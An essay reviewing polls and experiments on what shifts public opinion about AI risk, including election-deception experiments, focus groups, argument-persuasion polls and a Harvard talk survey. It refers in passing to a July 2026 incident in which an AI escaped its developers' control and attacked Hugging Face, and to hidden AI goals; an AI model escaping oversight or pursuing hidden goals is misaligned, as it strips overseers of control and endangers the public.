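Nobody seems to have published a follow-up survey showing whether the forecasters who were so wrong about progress have become more worried about extinction. The skeptics' answers in 2023 suggest that they would not change their minds much. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as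 strong a "yes" as anyone could have imagined, but by the skeptics' own estimates it should hardly change how they see the risk.

This was because the skeptics doubted that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, thought it very hard to kill everyone, and expected humans to respond to early dangers. A proof in number theory does not affect any of these beliefs. However, many skeptics also placed some of the danger after 2100. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, said he would see the danger very differently over the next few centuries than over this one. If AI is progressing faster than the skeptics expected, some of that danger may come sooner, and their estimates for this century should rise at least a little.

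## Experiments on what changes people's views of AI risk

Polls could not separate the effect of the July escape from that of other news, but an experiment can isolate a single cause. If researchers randomly choose who reads about an incident, the readers and non-readers otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the reading. Horowitz used this method to study opinion on autonomous weapons.

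Experiments are less realistic than polls taken after an event. Participants usually read a few paragraphs once and answer questions minutes later, whereas a real event can stay in the news for weeks while people argue about it with their friends. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, particularly if they have just read something alarming about AI and are then asked whether to restrict it.

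### Reading about an incident

The best test of how incidents affect support for regulation is about election campaigns. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, randomly divided 1,985 Americans from an online panel into four groups. One group of 497 read examples of campaigns using AI to deceive voters, a category that includes fake videos and bots posing as ordinary citizens. Two groups read about campaigns using AI for office work or to reach voters, and a control group of 497 read nothing.

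Participants then said whether the development and use of powerful AI "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In the control group 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. The margin of error for this difference is:

1.96 × √( 0.29 × 0.71/497 + 0.38 × 0.62/497 ) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 points

The 9-point difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. People who had read about deception also felt less in control of their own lives and were more inclined to put safety ahead of innovation.

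In a second experiment, with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, Jungherr and colleagues named the party responsible for the deception. This did not significantly lower participants' opinions of that party, even among its opponents. But Democrats again became more willing to halt AI, whichever party was to blame.

These were cases of people misusing AI, not of AI acting against its developers' intentions. The control group read nothing, so another unflattering text about AI might have had the same effect. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a ban in a questionnaire, which may be why 29% did so without reading anything. However, Jungherr and colleagues think that short texts may understate the effect of repeated and more emotional coverage.

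The effect of the July 2026 escape on people's views has been tested less rigorously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. In late July the script included warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the escape and the attack on Hugging Face. It reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

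Engagious gives no figures and had no control group. It had also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so the escape was not needed to persuade them to support regulation.

Three or four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, most of the August participants had not heard of the attack. Focus groups are too small to show how common this was nationally, but the polls may have changed so little partly because many people did not know there had been a warning shot.

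*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* summarizes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. One version of each story followed a single victim and the other gave statistics. Both versions raised concern, but the stories about a victim raised it more, and readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was the only hypothetical one, about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, which suggests that an incident doesn't have to be real to worry people. The summary doesn't give the size of the effects. The results suggest that the July incident is less effective as a warning because its victim was a company.

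### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

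Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Reading about existential risk had inconsistent effects on people's views of AI's present harms. In the first experiment, those who read about it also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what distraction would produce. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and its participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines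 they had seen.

Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that one worry does not simply replace another in a reader's mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a regulator with a fixed staff has to choose what to investigate.

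### Asking people whether they have changed

Noah Wilson ran a pilot study in which 100 Americans read one of four short texts on AI risk, taking about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and family.

Wilson asked people how the reading had affected their concern instead of measuring it before and after, which weakens the result. Few people remember exactly how worried they were three minutes earlier, and "more concerned" is the polite answer after being given an alarming text. Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate shift in concern. But that statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much the results differed between the four texts, not the effect of reading one, and the differences were not significant.

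AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a much smaller effect from an informal poll. People estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. Their estimates rose by about 1.3% on average, with 20% of people raising their estimate, 15% lowering it and 65% giving the same answer.

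One of the eleven arguments was a fake. AI Impacts presented the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Readers rated it the third most compelling, which suggests that some people will call almost anything persuasive, though it did worse than most at raising readers' estimates of the risk.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. This format is closer to how people hear about AI risk outside a survey, where somebody usually disagrees.

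The argument from expert opinion did worst. It gave 5% as an example of the risk experts see, and a commenter suggested that this lowered people's estimates, because half of them had started at 11% or more. If so, quoting worried experts can reassure people who were already more worried than they are.

### The talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who had doubted that warning shots would change much, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 of roughly 180 people who answered the same questions before and after.

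People estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most people (61%) did not change their answer.

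| Familiarity with the subject before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The survey had no control group, although outside news is unlikely to have changed many minds within an hour. A bigger problem is that people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, then answered the same question again after hearing the speaker argue for one answer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the later estimates, even though the survey was anonymous.

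They also asked about familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of the pattern in the table. But it makes sense that newcomers would change most, since the others had already heard the arguments. In the expert row, only two people changed their answers.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may have made the others worry. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and some respondents did so for a living.

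### Trying the technology, or hearing that more is coming

Using AI does not seem to frighten people. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, some of whom tried generative AI, which produces text or images. Those who tried it did not see themselves as more at risk from automation and felt more positive about the technology, though they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. This fits the small change in Pew's poll just after ChatGPT's release.

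Telling people that far more capable AI is close had little effect either. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed 2,440 American adults forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income. Earlier dates affected Bengio much more, but unlike most people who read a forecast, he already knew the arguments about the danger.

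### Which failures people notice

People can learn about a failure from an incident only if they recognize the failure. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents but involving an invented chatbot. In one, a user who is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for recipes. The 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists had checked which kind each one illustrated.

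Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they often missed failures caused by developers' earlier decisions, such as how a company collects and uses data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use these tools well without knowing about harmful practices in how companies build them.

The scenarios dealt with everyday harms, but the result matters for AI risk too, because the hidden goals Bostrom worried about would not show up in a chatbot's answers either.

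### Events against arguments

Accounts of particular incidents seem to persuade people more than general arguments or warnings from executives. Participants in Jungherr and colleagues' study became noticeably more willing to halt AI, while most participants in AI Impacts' study didn't change their estimates. But these results are hard to compare because the first study measured a policy preference and the second a probability, and Engagious's two scripts differed too much for a clean comparison. A fair test would randomly assign people to read either an account of the July escape or an argument of the same length, then ask both groups the same questions.

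Ward's nerve agent story suggests that vividness may matter more than truth, though skeptics find it harder to call a real incident science fiction.

### How long the effects last

None of these researchers reports questioning the same people again weeks later, so the experiments can't show whether the effects last. Pew's polls give some reason to doubt that they do, because the level of concern stayed flat after 2023. It should have climbed steadily if every alarming story produced a lasting rise like the one in Jungherr and colleagues' experiment.

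The effects may fade within days. Alternatively, most people may never read the stories, as the focus groups suggest, or may hear counterarguments that cancel out their effect, as in the AI Impacts round that included them.

### From concern to salience

It is also unclear whether people who become more concerned then think about AI more often. A questionnaire about AI prompts people to think about the subject, so their answers are little guide to what they will think about the next day. Their behavior would be better evidence. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, but they wrote mainly about what people believed.

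*From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations with two partner organizations, argues that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. It recommends talking about closer harms such as lost jobs. This might draw more attention to AI, but people who mobilize over jobs may want retraining or compensation, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

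People may not need to be more concerned about AI to support regulating it. Americans mostly agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction while worrying little from day to day, and Engagious found support for regulation even among people who didn't fear a catastrophe. In the AI Policy Institute's survey *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. In the same survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, though this doesn't show that they would base their own votes on it.
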